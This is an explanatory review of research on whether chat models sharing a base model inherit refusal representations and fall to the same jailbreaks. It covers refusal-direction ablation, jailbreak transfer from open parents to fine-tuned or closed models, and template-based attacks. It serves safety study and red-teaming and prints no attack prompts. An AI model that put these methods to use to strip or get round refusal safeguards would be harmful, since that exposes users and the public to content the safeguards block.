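# Inherited refusal representations and shared jailbreak vulnerability in models built on one base

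## The question and the ideas it rests on

A chat model is a language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, that has been trained further to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Few organisations train such a network from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of advanced AI, puts the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most developers take a model that someone else has released and train it a little further, and they increasingly choose the same parent models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted new adaptations of the leading open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Alibaba's Qwen models were the parents of 1% of these adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026.

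Models built on the same base model may share weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and some jailbreaks work on several models from the same base. One proposed explanation is that these models inherit a single internal representation of refusal, so a prompt that bypasses it in one model also bypasses it in the others. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that a widely used model's vulnerabilities can affect a large range of applications built on it.

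### How developers make a chat model

A neural network's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, and nobody has yet trained it to decline certain requests.

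Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good replies, including refusals. Preference training then adjusts the model's weights to favour the kind of reply that raters preferred when comparing replies to the same prompt. Some developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons and then reinforce the replies it scores highly, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the comparisons directly. A company that adopts the finished chat model may fine-tune it again, for example on maths problems or its own documents. This task fine-tuning often has no safety aim.

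Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every training stage for one family of open models in *Olmo 3*. Their base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then on 50 or 100 billion more to handle long documents. They then made three lines of descendants, which are models made by training an existing model further. One line reasons at length before answering, one answers directly, and one went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the larger reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Such short post-training makes it plausible that much of the base model's internal structure survives, though the length of a training stage is weak evidence about what it changes.

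Olmo 3 also shows that base training and post-training are no longer clearly separate. The middle stage of its base training deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A pattern resembling refusal in a modern base model could therefore come from assistant-style data that the developer added, rather than from ordinary text. Sometimes outsiders cannot examine the base model at all. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, so anyone who adapts it starts from a model that has already been post-trained.

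### Activations, layers and directions

Inside the network, each token of the prompt becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and from those of earlier tokens, and adds the result to what was there:

new vector = old vector + the layer's contribution.

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Activations in deeper layers tend to carry more abstract information than those near the input, and the last layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token.

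An activation is a point in a space with many dimensions, and its projection on a direction is a single number that measures how far it extends along that direction. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 on the horizontal axis. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, leaving (0, 4). In general, for an activation *x* and a direction *r* of length one, the projection is *r*·*x*, and ablation replaces *x* with *x* − (*r*·*x*)*r*, which leaves the part of *x* at right angles to *r* unchanged.

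Researchers care about directions because of a widely held hypothesis that networks represent each recognisable concept as its own direction, called a feature. Earlier work had reported directions for concepts including sentiment, truth and humour. Finding a direction that correlates with a concept is fairly easy. Intervening on it is a stronger test, because ablating the direction or adding more of it should change a behaviour if the direction matters to that behaviour. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests.

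Directions are hard to compare between two models trained from different random starting weights, because the same coordinate may represent different things in each. The 300th number in an activation, for example, may relate to grammar in one model and to nothing recognisable in the other. Descendants of one base start with the same weights and therefore the same coordinates, though further training can move them away from these.

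### Two kinds of inheritance

"Inheriting refusal" can describe two histories. In one, two developers separately train the same raw base model to refuse, producing sibling models. Anything the siblings inherited was in the base before safety training, so if they refuse by the same internal means, both rounds of training must have drawn on the same material in the base. In the other, a developer takes a released chat model that already refuses and fine-tunes it for a task. The chat model's weights contain a working refusal mechanism, which the fine-tuned model keeps as long as fine-tuning does not disrupt it.

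Finding the same mechanism in siblings would be the more surprising result, but papers often blur the difference by calling both raw base models and safety-trained chat models "pretrained". In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) say they study how vulnerabilities pass from pretrained to fine-tuned models, but their parent models were eight released chat models, including Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen2.5-7b-Instruct. They fine-tuned each on five datasets covering general instructions, coding and school mathematics, then tested jailbreaks found on the parent against its descendants. Jailbreaks from a model's own parent transferred better than jailbreaks from unrelated parents. This is good evidence that weaknesses in a safety-trained model can outlast task fine-tuning. It has little bearing on whether two companies that start from the same raw base, and each do their own safety training,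 will end up with the same weaknesses.

The adoption figures have the same ambiguity. Developers use Hugging Face's "base_model" label for a model's parent whether that parent is a raw base or a finished chat model, so the 69% share for Qwen measures descent from either kind.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The proposed explanation contains three claims, and each could be false while the ones before it are true:

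1. In each chat model, refusal depends on a few directions in its activations.
2. Descendants of one model share those directions.
3. Jailbreaks that defeat several descendants do so because the descendants share those directions.

The idea that refusal depends on a single direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating one direction in each model sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Given later work, it is safer to say "a few directions" than "one". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that call for refusal, and found that different types of refusal have distinct directions with a large common component. Ablating a direction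 drawn from all 11 sets combined suppressed refusal broadly.

None of this requires models built on the same base to refuse in the same way. Each chat model could depend on a few directions of its own. One round of safety training could attach refusal to a feature for danger, while another round on the same base attaches it to a feature for illegality. Task fine-tuning could also shift a direction that a model inherited.

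Even if models built on the same base share refusal directions, their shared jailbreaks may have another cause, because the models also inherit much else from the base. NIST describes one class of jailbreak that disguises a request in a form the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. Two models can both read the cipher because their base model learned to. If the safety data of both lacked such cases, both might comply, regardless of which directions they use to refuse.

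Studies often infer the causal claim from behaviour without testing it. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested jailbreaks on merged models, which combine several fine-tuned versions of one parent into a single network. One attack worked across many merges from the same parent, which the paper attributes to "correlated vulnerable directions" preserved in the family. But the individual fine-tuned models, which have the same parent, were much less vulnerable to it. Ancestry alone cannot explain that difference, so something about merging must matter too.

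Tan and colleagues came closer to the mechanism by training a simple classifier to predict, from a parent's activations alone, which successful jailbreaks would also defeat a descendant the classifier had not seen. For descendants of Llama-2-7b-chat, its accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the fifteenth layer on. They suggest that fine-tuning preserves the part of activation space that matters for safety, and that transferable prompts push activations out of it. The result ties transfer to the parent's internal state, but the classifier can use any feature of the activations that predicts success, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it found the refusal direction.

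### Access to the weights and access to the prompt

Much of the evidence about refusal directions comes from experiments that alter a model's activations or weights, for example to ablate a direction. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public, but not by typing into a chat window. NIST similarly distinguishes model control, the ability to modify a model's weights, from query access, the ability to send it inputs and read the outputs. A jailbreak, as NIST uses the term, requires only query access.

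In the setting that Tan and colleagues studied, the attacker has the parent's weights but cannot send trial prompts to the descendant, which is the model under attack. The attacker uses the parent to find a prompt, then sends only that prompt to the descendant. NIST notes that this kind of transfer lets attackers use open models to find attacks on closed ones.

Stopping refusals by ablating a direction, which requires weight access, shows that refusal needs that direction, but not that jailbreak prompts work by suppressing it. A prompt may instead avoid triggering refusal in the first place. A prompt can also change activations only through the model's processing of its words, and it changes them along many directions at once, so there may be no wording that has the same effect as ablating a single direction.

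If two descendants have the same refusal direction, an intervention that removes it should disable refusal in both. Whether one prompt defeats both also depends on how each model turns that prompt into activations. Two models with unrelated refusal directions may also fall to the same jailbreak because it works against nearly every model. To support the causal claim, researchers need to test whether a jailbreak lowers the projection onto the refusal direction in the models it defeats, and whether restoring that projection brings refusal back. Arditi and colleagues examined how one kind of adversarial text interferes with the refusal direction, but they called that part of their work preliminary.

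### What to compare siblings with

If two sibling models fail on many of the same jailbreaks, that alone is weak evidence that their shared ancestry is the cause. Most chat models refuse the bluntest harmful requests and most fail on the strongest jailbreaks, so models will agree to some extent whatever their history.

Tan and colleagues compared parents and their descendants with unrelated models, and the same comparison could be made for siblings. But a higher transfer rate within a family might reflect the data or the safety training rather than the inherited weights. Llama and Gemma models, for example, differ in pretraining data, architecture and safety training, any of which could make them fail on different prompts.

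A better control changes only the pretraining run, which is one complete training of a base model. A second run on the same data gives a different base model because the starting weights and the order of the data are normally random. If both base models then receive the same post-training, the resulting models form a same-data pair, which shares everything that siblings share except the pretraining run. Subtracting the pair's agreement from the siblings' agreement therefore estimates how much sharing a base model adds to agreement.

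Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, made this comparison at scale. They took one-billion-parameter base models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset, and gave every base the same supervised fine-tuning, including safety examples, followed by DPO. They did this twice for each base, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's vulnerability profile is the share of its answers to each prompt that were not refusals. On average, these profiles correlated at 0.984 for two models built on the same base, 0.811 for models built on different bases pretrained on the same data, and 0.779 for models whose bases were pretrained on different data.

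Models built on the same base share both the text the base learned from and the particular network that training produced. The comparison with different data separates the two. Keeping the post-training the same is just as important. If the members of a same-data pair had learned to refuse from different examples, their disagreements might come from those examples but be attributed to the inherited base.

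Such experiments are rare because repeating a pretraining run takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of seven billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips. Their own largest models have one billion parameters, far fewer than leading chat models. The design also measures only the effect of the pretraining run as a whole. Siblings share all of their base model's features, including those for ciphers and role-play as well as any that refusal later uses, so a gap between siblings and same-data pairs would fit the hypothesis but not establish its causal claim.

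The result also does not apply directly to descendants of a released chat model. The matching control for those models would be a second chat model, pretrained in a separate run on the same data, given the same post-training, and then fine-tuned on the same tasks.

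## Whether models built on one base break on the same prompts

Two models built on one base fail on almost exactly the same jailbreaks if their post-training differs only in the order of the examples. But models built on different bases also largely agree, and changing the safety data can reduce agreement more than changing the base. Most of the evidence comes from the 150 models that Chang and colleagues trained. Chang and colleagues know of no earlier study that repeated a pretraining run on the same data, gave both base models the same safety training and compared which jailbreaks worked on them.

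### The models and the prompts

The base models come from DataDecide, a public suite, and were each trained on 100 billion tokens. The suite's 25 datasets are filtered versions and mixtures of a few large text collections, so they probably differ less from one another than competing companies' private datasets do.

The post-training followed Tülu 3, an open recipe whose supervised stage has 866,138 examples, 110,800 of them about safety. Siblings differ only in the order of their examples, so they are about as alike as two separately post-trained models can be, and much more alike than models from two companies would be.

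The 3,212 jailbreak prompts come from two public collections, with 2,000 from WildJailbreak and 1,212 from HarmBench. Each of the HarmBench prompts combines one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates, which are reusable texts designed to get around refusals. The researchers first dropped prompts that overlapped heavily with the post-training data, because a model might have learned to refuse those particular prompts.

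WildGuard, an automated classifier, labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The vulnerability profiles leave out incoherent answers.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Chat models generate text partly at random, so 20 answers give only a rough estimate of how often a jailbreak prompt succeeds. If the true rate is 50%, a model might refuse 9 times out of 20 and an identical copy 12 times. The measured success rates of two identical models would therefore correlate at less than 1 across prompts.

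To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves, computed a profile from each half and correlated the two. From this they estimated the model's reliability, ρ, which is the correlation to expect between two full sets of 20 answers from the same model. They then divided the raw correlation *r* between models *a* and *b* by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

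corrected correlation = *r* / √(ρₐρ_b).

The first 12 models, all trained on one dataset, had reliabilities of around 0.945. Dividing the average raw correlation between siblings, 0.930, by 0.945 gives a corrected correlation of 0.984. The same correction raised the average for same-data pairs from 0.767 to 0.811.

To check the method, the researchers repeated the post-training of the same 12 models from the same bases, with the examples in the same order, and changed only how the computation was spread across processors. The two versions of each model should behave alike, and their corrected correlation was 0.9999.

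### How much a shared base adds

Siblings had an average correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for same-data pairs. Chang and colleagues call this difference of 0.173 the ancestry gap. It ranged from 0.145 to 0.209 across datasets. Even the least similar sibling pair had a higher correlation (0.966) than the most similar same-data pair (0.857).

Sharing a dataset mattered much less than sharing a pretraining run. The correlation was 0.779 for pairs of models whose bases learned from different data, and only 0.032 higher for pairs whose bases learned from the same data. The researchers had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the pretraining run.

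The choice of dataset may affect how often a model fails more than which prompts it fails on. Differences between datasets accounted for about 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates, and differences between runs on the same dataset accounted for 32%. These estimates are very uncertain, and when a second classifier labelled the answers, differences between runs accounted for more of the variation than differences between datasets.

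A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify the base it came from. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, then matched each remaining model to the reference with the most similar profile. This identified the right run all 75 times, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the dataset behind an unfamiliar run was much harder. A similar method got 24 of 50 right, where guessing would average two.

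The ranking of attacks also depends on the pretraining run. The most successful of the 91 templates was the same for both models in 67% of sibling pairs, but in only 27% of same-data pairs. Some of this instability is noise, since each template appears in only 5 to 24 prompts and even siblings disagreed a third of the time. The effect of the run is clearer when the templates differ more. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on its sibling 2.2% of the time and on a same-data partner 25.3% of the time. A developer who pretrains a model again on the same data should therefore not assume that the most successful jailbreaks on the old model will also be the most successful on the new one.

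### How much agreement exists without a shared base

The correlation of 0.811 for same-data pairs is high. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one profile that a linear prediction from the other explains. That share is about 97% for siblings, 66% for same-data pairs and 61% for models whose bases learned from different data. Much of the agreement between siblings would therefore exist even if they had separate bases.

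One reason is that some prompts are easy, and others hard, for nearly every model to refuse. Another is that all 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples, so they share any gaps in that training.

The strongest jailbreaks work nearly as well when the base changes. For each model, Chang and colleagues picked the 10% of prompts that succeeded most often and tried them on other models. They used separate sets of answers to choose and score the prompts, so that chance successes would not inflate the original model's score. The prompts' success rate was 99.4% of the original rate on siblings, 93.1% on same-data partners, and 91.9% on models whose bases had learned from different data. The loss was larger under a stricter test, which required prompts to succeed at least nine times in ten on both models. In that test, 75.0% carried over to siblings and 60.9% to same-data partners.

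Complete reversals, in which a prompt succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other, were rare. They occurred in about 0.2% of comparisons between same-data partners, about 0.4% when the datasets also differed, and only one of 240,825 comparisons between siblings. However, only 0.4% of prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time on all 150 models.

So a prompt that jailbreaks two of these siblings would quite likely have jailbroken them on separate bases too. But agreement without a shared base may be unusually high in this experiment, because all the base models have the same size and architecture and were trained on the same amount of text. Chang and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a released model from outside the suite that had nearly the same post-training. Its profile correlated with those of their 150 models at 0.636 on average, well below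 0.779. Unrelated commercial models, which also differ in post-training, might agree even less.

### Removing the effects of easy and hard prompts

The HarmBench prompts make it possible to remove some of the agreement that comes from difficulty. Because the same templates and requests recur in many combinations, Chang and colleagues could estimate for each model how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse:

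non-refusal rate = model's average + template effect + request effect + remainder.

Suppose a template raises a model's non-refusal rate by 20 percentage points on average and a particular request lowers it by 10. Together they should put the rate 10 points above the model's average. If the actual rate is 40 points above average, the remainder is 30 points, so this template works unusually well with this request.

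The researchers then correlated only the remainders. The correlation stayed high between siblings, at 0.946, but fell to 0.421 for same-data pairs and 0.365 for models from different datasets. The gap between siblings and same-data pairs on these prompts grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

Much of the agreement between same-data pairs is about which templates are strong and which requests are hard. Siblings also agree on which particular combinations of template and request work, which is difficult to explain without something specific to their base. However, the 0.525 correlation does not measure the effect of ancestry on jailbreaks in general, because it describes only the variation left after removing template strength and request difficulty, the two largest sources of agreement. After the same removal, models from different datasets still correlate at 0.365, perhaps because some templates suit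 some requests whatever the model, or because the models share post-training.

### Repeating a run from the same starting point

Models built on one base have in common the random weights the base started from and the order of its training data. To test whether these explain the agreement, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and data order.

The repeated runs did not reproduce the original. Graphics processors can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these differences grow during training. In a short test, the weights of such runs already differed after the first step. By the end of full training, the distance between a repeated run's weights and the original's was about 94% of the distance between runs that started from different weights.

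After the same post-training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844. On this dataset, siblings correlated at 0.985 and ordinary same-data pairs at 0.814, so sharing the whole starting point closed only about 18% of the gap between those two groups. Sharing only the bases' initial weights or only their data order had no detectable effect. Models correlated at 0.822 in either case and at 0.823 when their bases shared neither.

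These reruns cover only one dataset, but they suggest that sibling models agree because they inherit one particular trained network. They do not show which of that network's features matter. To test whether refusal directions matter, Chang and colleagues also swapped these directions between models and altered projections onto them.

### When the safety data differs

Two companies building on the same base would normally use different safety data. Chang and colleagues came closer to this by replacing all 110,800 safety examples in the supervised stage with the same number from other public sources. The new set had as many refusals of harmful requests as the old one, and they left the rest of the post-training unchanged.

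Among models trained on the new safety data, siblings correlated at 0.966 and same-data pairs at 0.788. The gap of 0.178 is almost the same as before, so it is not peculiar to one safety dataset. But agreement fell sharply between models that had learned from different safety data, even when they shared a base. These are the average correlations for models from one pretraining dataset:

| Base model and safety data | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
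|---|---|---|---|
| Same base, same safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different bases, same safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same base, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different bases, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Across all prompts, changing the safety data lowered agreement more than changing the base did. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they limit their main conclusion to models with the same post-training. When the safety data differed, a shared base still raised the correlation by 0.088, about half as much as when the safety data was the same.

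Agreement on the WildJailbreak test prompts fell to 0.390, probably because only one group of models had been trained on similar prompts. Nearly half of the original safety examples came from WildJailbreak's training set, and the replacement data had none of them. On the HarmBench prompts, by contrast, models with the same base and different safety data agreed more than models with different bases and the same safety data. The influence of the base thus seems to depend on how closely the safety training matches the jailbreaks in the test.

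Profile matching could still identify a model's pretraining run when the safety data changed, but only by a small margin. With almost all the prompts, it identified the right run for all 12 models tested. On average, a model's profile correlated at 0.530 with the reference from its own run and at 0.501 with the closest reference from another run. With 50 random prompts, the method succeeded only 14% of the time.

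The comparison in the table uses only three base models and one alternative safety dataset, and every model had the same preference training. Two companies would probably also use different preference training, so agreement between their models might be lower than 0.558.

Models fine-tuned from a released chat model also inherit its safety training, and Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks for the chat model transfer best to its fine-tuned versions.

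### Errors in the labels and the size of the models

WildGuard often mistakes refusals of jailbreak prompts for compliance. It labelled 52.8% of the answers as non-refusals, but a comparison with human labels suggests the true figure is about 27.8%. Such mistakes could inflate the ancestry gap, because sibling models often write nearly identical answers, and a classifier that mislabels one will tend to mislabel the other the same way.

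Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers themselves, from four models on 100 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer or how WildGuard had labelled it. By the human labels, the average correlation was 0.156 higher for siblings than for same-data pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. These figures are not corrected for sampling noise, because each model gave only three answers per prompt. The classifier did not create the gap, but 100 prompts are too few to rule out that it exaggerated the gap considerably.

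A model that does not refuse may still give a harmless or irrelevant answer. When Chang and colleagues counted only answers that WildGuard labelled as harmful, the gap across the 25 datasets was 0.150, not much smaller than before.

It is harder to judge whether the result holds for larger models. On one dataset, the gap was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for one billion, a possible decline with size. When only harmful answers were counted, however, the gap rose from 0.064 for the smallest models to 0.165 for the largest. Neither pattern is a sound basis for predictions about models tens or hundreds of times larger.

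### Similar representations and transfer between released models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides evidence about larger models. It tested 20 released chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,329 prompts ten times. The prompts applied each of 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

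Their question was whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. Activations from different models are hard to compare directly, so they compared which prompts each model places close together. They recorded activations for 10,000 harmless instructions, about four-fifths of the way through each network, and found the 100 nearest neighbours of every instruction. Writing *G* and *G′* for the two models' sets of neighbour links, their measure is

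similarity = links in both *G* and *G′* / links in either *G* or *G′*.

The score equals 1 if the two models group the instructions identically and 0 if they have no neighbours in common. Rotating one model's activation space does not change it, so two models can score highly even if their coordinates differ.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. A prompt succeeded if at least one of the second model's ten answers scored 0.5 or higher. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen successful prompt had a higher average score on the first model than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. They averaged the two directions for each pair of models.

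No pair of models with highly similar representations had weak jailbreak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for shared jailbreaks. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is some evidence that representations matter in large models as well as small ones.

Like other comparisons between model families, this one cannot separate the effect of ancestry from the effects of similar data, architecture and safety training. The measure also uses only harmless instructions, chosen so that refusal would not affect it. It therefore reflects how models represent text in general, and a link between this measure and jailbreak transfer is not evidence of a shared refusal direction. If anything, such a link favours the broader explanation that models fail on the same prompts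 because they interpret them in similar ways.

Angell and colleagues tested for a causal link, not just a correlation, by making models more similar. In three experiments, they trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, with the teacher drawn from another family. They added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data so that it would still refuse them. Similarity between student and teacher rose in all three experiments, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher.

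The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the models' representations, not only gaps in safety training. The experiment supports a role for representations, but imitation also changes a student's style and its tendency to comply, either of which could affect transfer. Students trained for equally long on a third model's answers would be a useful comparison. Similarity and transfer also did not rise together during training, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. Still, none of the students was derived from its teacher, so models can come to share more jailbreaks without sharing a base.

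## How refusal is represented inside a model

If siblings fail on the same jailbreaks because they inherited one refusal mechanism, researchers should be able to find that mechanism in the models' activations. The main evidence for a single mechanism is that ablating one direction in the activations stops most refusals of harmful requests in many open chat models. However, later experiments found that several different directions can have the same effect, that models represent harm partly separately from refusal, and that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

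### Calculating and ablating the direction

The refusal direction *r* is a model's average activation on a set of harmful requests minus its average activation on a set of harmless ones, both taken at one layer and one token position. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests, such as their topics, and leaves the differences between the two sets. Those differences may include things other than harm, such as writing style.

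Ablation needs only the orientation of *r*, so researchers divide *r* by its own length to get *r̂*. Ablation then turns an activation *h* into

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*r̂*)*r̂*.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates and the difference of means were (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). The activation *h* = (5, 2) has a projection onto *r̂* of 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. Ablation subtracts 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68), which leaves *h′* = (2.24, −1.68). The projection of *h′* is 2.24 × 0.6 − 1.68 × 0.8 = 0, so nothing along the refusal direction remains. Both coordinates changed because the refusal direction has a nonzero component along each axis.

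To test whether refusal needs the direction, researchers usually ablate it at every layer and every token, so that later layers cannot write it back in. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they add *r* to the activations at a single layer, which moves the activation of a harmless request towards the harmful average.

### The evidence for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues calculated their difference-of-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Each layer and token position gives a different direction, so they compared the candidates on a second set of requests and kept the one that changed refusal most while disturbing other behaviour least. They describe their result as an existence proof. It shows that each model has at least one direction with these effects, but not that every difference of means has them.

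The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some had learned to refuse through preference training and others through fine-tuning on examples, so the result does not depend on one kind of safety training. Adding the refusal direction could produce absurd refusals. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Ablation barely affected most other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics models refuse to discuss.

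The effect on refusal varied between models. On another set of 159 harmful requests, Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78% after ablation. Llama 2 70B did so for 62.9% without its default system prompt, but only 4.4% with it. This prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, contains explicit safety guidelines, though further tests suggested that its wording does not fully explain the difference between the two families. Llama 2 can apparently still refuse by some other means after ablation, at least when it is instructed to be cautious.

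These tests also don't show what the direction means. Arditi and colleagues point out that it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation. The name "refusal direction" describes only the effect of changing it.

Other groups have since repeated the ablation. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it reduced the share of harmful requests that four chat models refused from 92–99% to 2–6%. Ablating a random direction had no effect, so the loss of refusal did not come from removing just any direction. But this control is fairly weak, because activations usually have a very small projection onto a random direction. Ablating a direction with an equally large projection but no known link to refusal would be a stricter comparison.

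The effect was smaller in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), where ablation lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The refusal rate on harmless requests stayed at 0%. Ablation thus seems to have a reliably large effect, but the share of the original refusals that remains varies from a few per cent to nearly a third.

### What ablation leaves open

A mechanism with many parts may fail when it loses one of them, so a successful ablation does not show that the whole mechanism lies along the ablated direction. Lee and colleagues also tried a harder test, which was to restore refusal in models that had stopped refusing after further training by adding the original model's refusal direction back into their activations.

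In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction restored refusals to at most 37% of harmful requests, compared with 92% originally. In a Qwen model it restored them to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, up from none originally. Adding the direction made the Qwen model refuse without restoring its ability to tell which requests to refuse.

In a related test, they copied the original model's entire activation at one layer into the altered model, which restored refusal to between 85% and 100%. They then copied only the part along the single direction that captured the largest share of the difference between the two models. In OLMo 2 13B, this restored 82% at one layer, compared with 93% for the full copy, and 100% at another layer. It restored at most 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and 17% in Yi 1.5 9B.

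One direction may therefore carry nearly all of the missing information in one model and very little in another. The comparison is indirect, because it depends on what the extra training destroyed as well as on how refusal normally works. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the refusal mechanism is equally simple in every chat model where one ablation disables it.

### Recognising harm and refusing

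The harmful requests used to calculate *r* differ from the harmless ones both in their content and in being refused by the model, so a difference of means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues addressed this problem in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), they found that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. Information about harm is already present at the last token of the user's request, while Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from the tokens between the request and the reply.

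In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked models a question that had to be answered "Certainly" or "No", designed so that harmfulness and refusal should favour opposite answers. Adding the harmfulness direction made models answer "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction made them answer "No". These opposite effects suggest that the two directions are not versions of the same signal.

The experiment also suggests that the refusal direction may promote the words models typically use to refuse, rather than a general decision to withhold help. Answering a question with "No" is different from declining to answer it. Lee and colleagues found that ablating the direction in the final layer alone was enough to eliminate refusal, which fits this interpretation, since the model finalizes its next word in that layer.

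Models can also stop refusing harmful requests while their activations still distinguish those requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from a chat model's activations, then applied it unchanged after further training had removed nearly all refusals. Across six models, the probability that the classifier scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one was between 0.75 and 0.995 (chance is 0.5).

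Vocabulary explains much of this separation, since a classifier that saw only which words each request contained scored about 0.84. The base models scored 0.91 to 0.94, so most of the distinction existed before safety training. Further training often shifted all the scores up or down together. This preserved the ranking of requests, but the classifier's original cut-off between harmful and harmless stopped working. If refusal depends on a similar cut-off, such a shift could stop refusal while leaving the information about harm in place.

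### Several directions that each control refusal

A difference of means always yields a single direction, so it cannot show whether other directions would have worked as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimisation to find directions that make a model answer harmful requests when ablated and refuse harmless ones when added, without changing its other behaviour.

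Ablating the optimised directions suppressed refusal about as effectively as ablating the difference of means, and did less damage to other behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference of means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average. The difference of means therefore seems to mix refusal with other information, as one might expect, since the two datasets it compares differ in several ways.

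Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They searched for sets of directions *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, all at right angles to one another, such that every combination

λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

also controls refusal. Such a region is called a cone. With two directions, *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1), it is the quarter of the plane between them, so (0.6, 0.8) belongs to it and (0.6, −0.8) does not. The rule excludes negative multiples because moving backwards along one of the directions would weaken refusal.

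The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they examined. The larger cones worked less well because more of the directions in them had little effect. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, performance fell faster in the small models as the cones grew. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions. Activations have 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

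Two directions at right angles to each other can still belong to one mechanism. Ablating one of them in an early layer changes what later layers compute, which may affect the other. When the researchers compared the difference of means with an optimised direction at right angles to it, they found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions *a* and *b* meet it if, at every layer, ablating *b* leaves the cosine similarity between *a* and the activations unchanged, and vice versa. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

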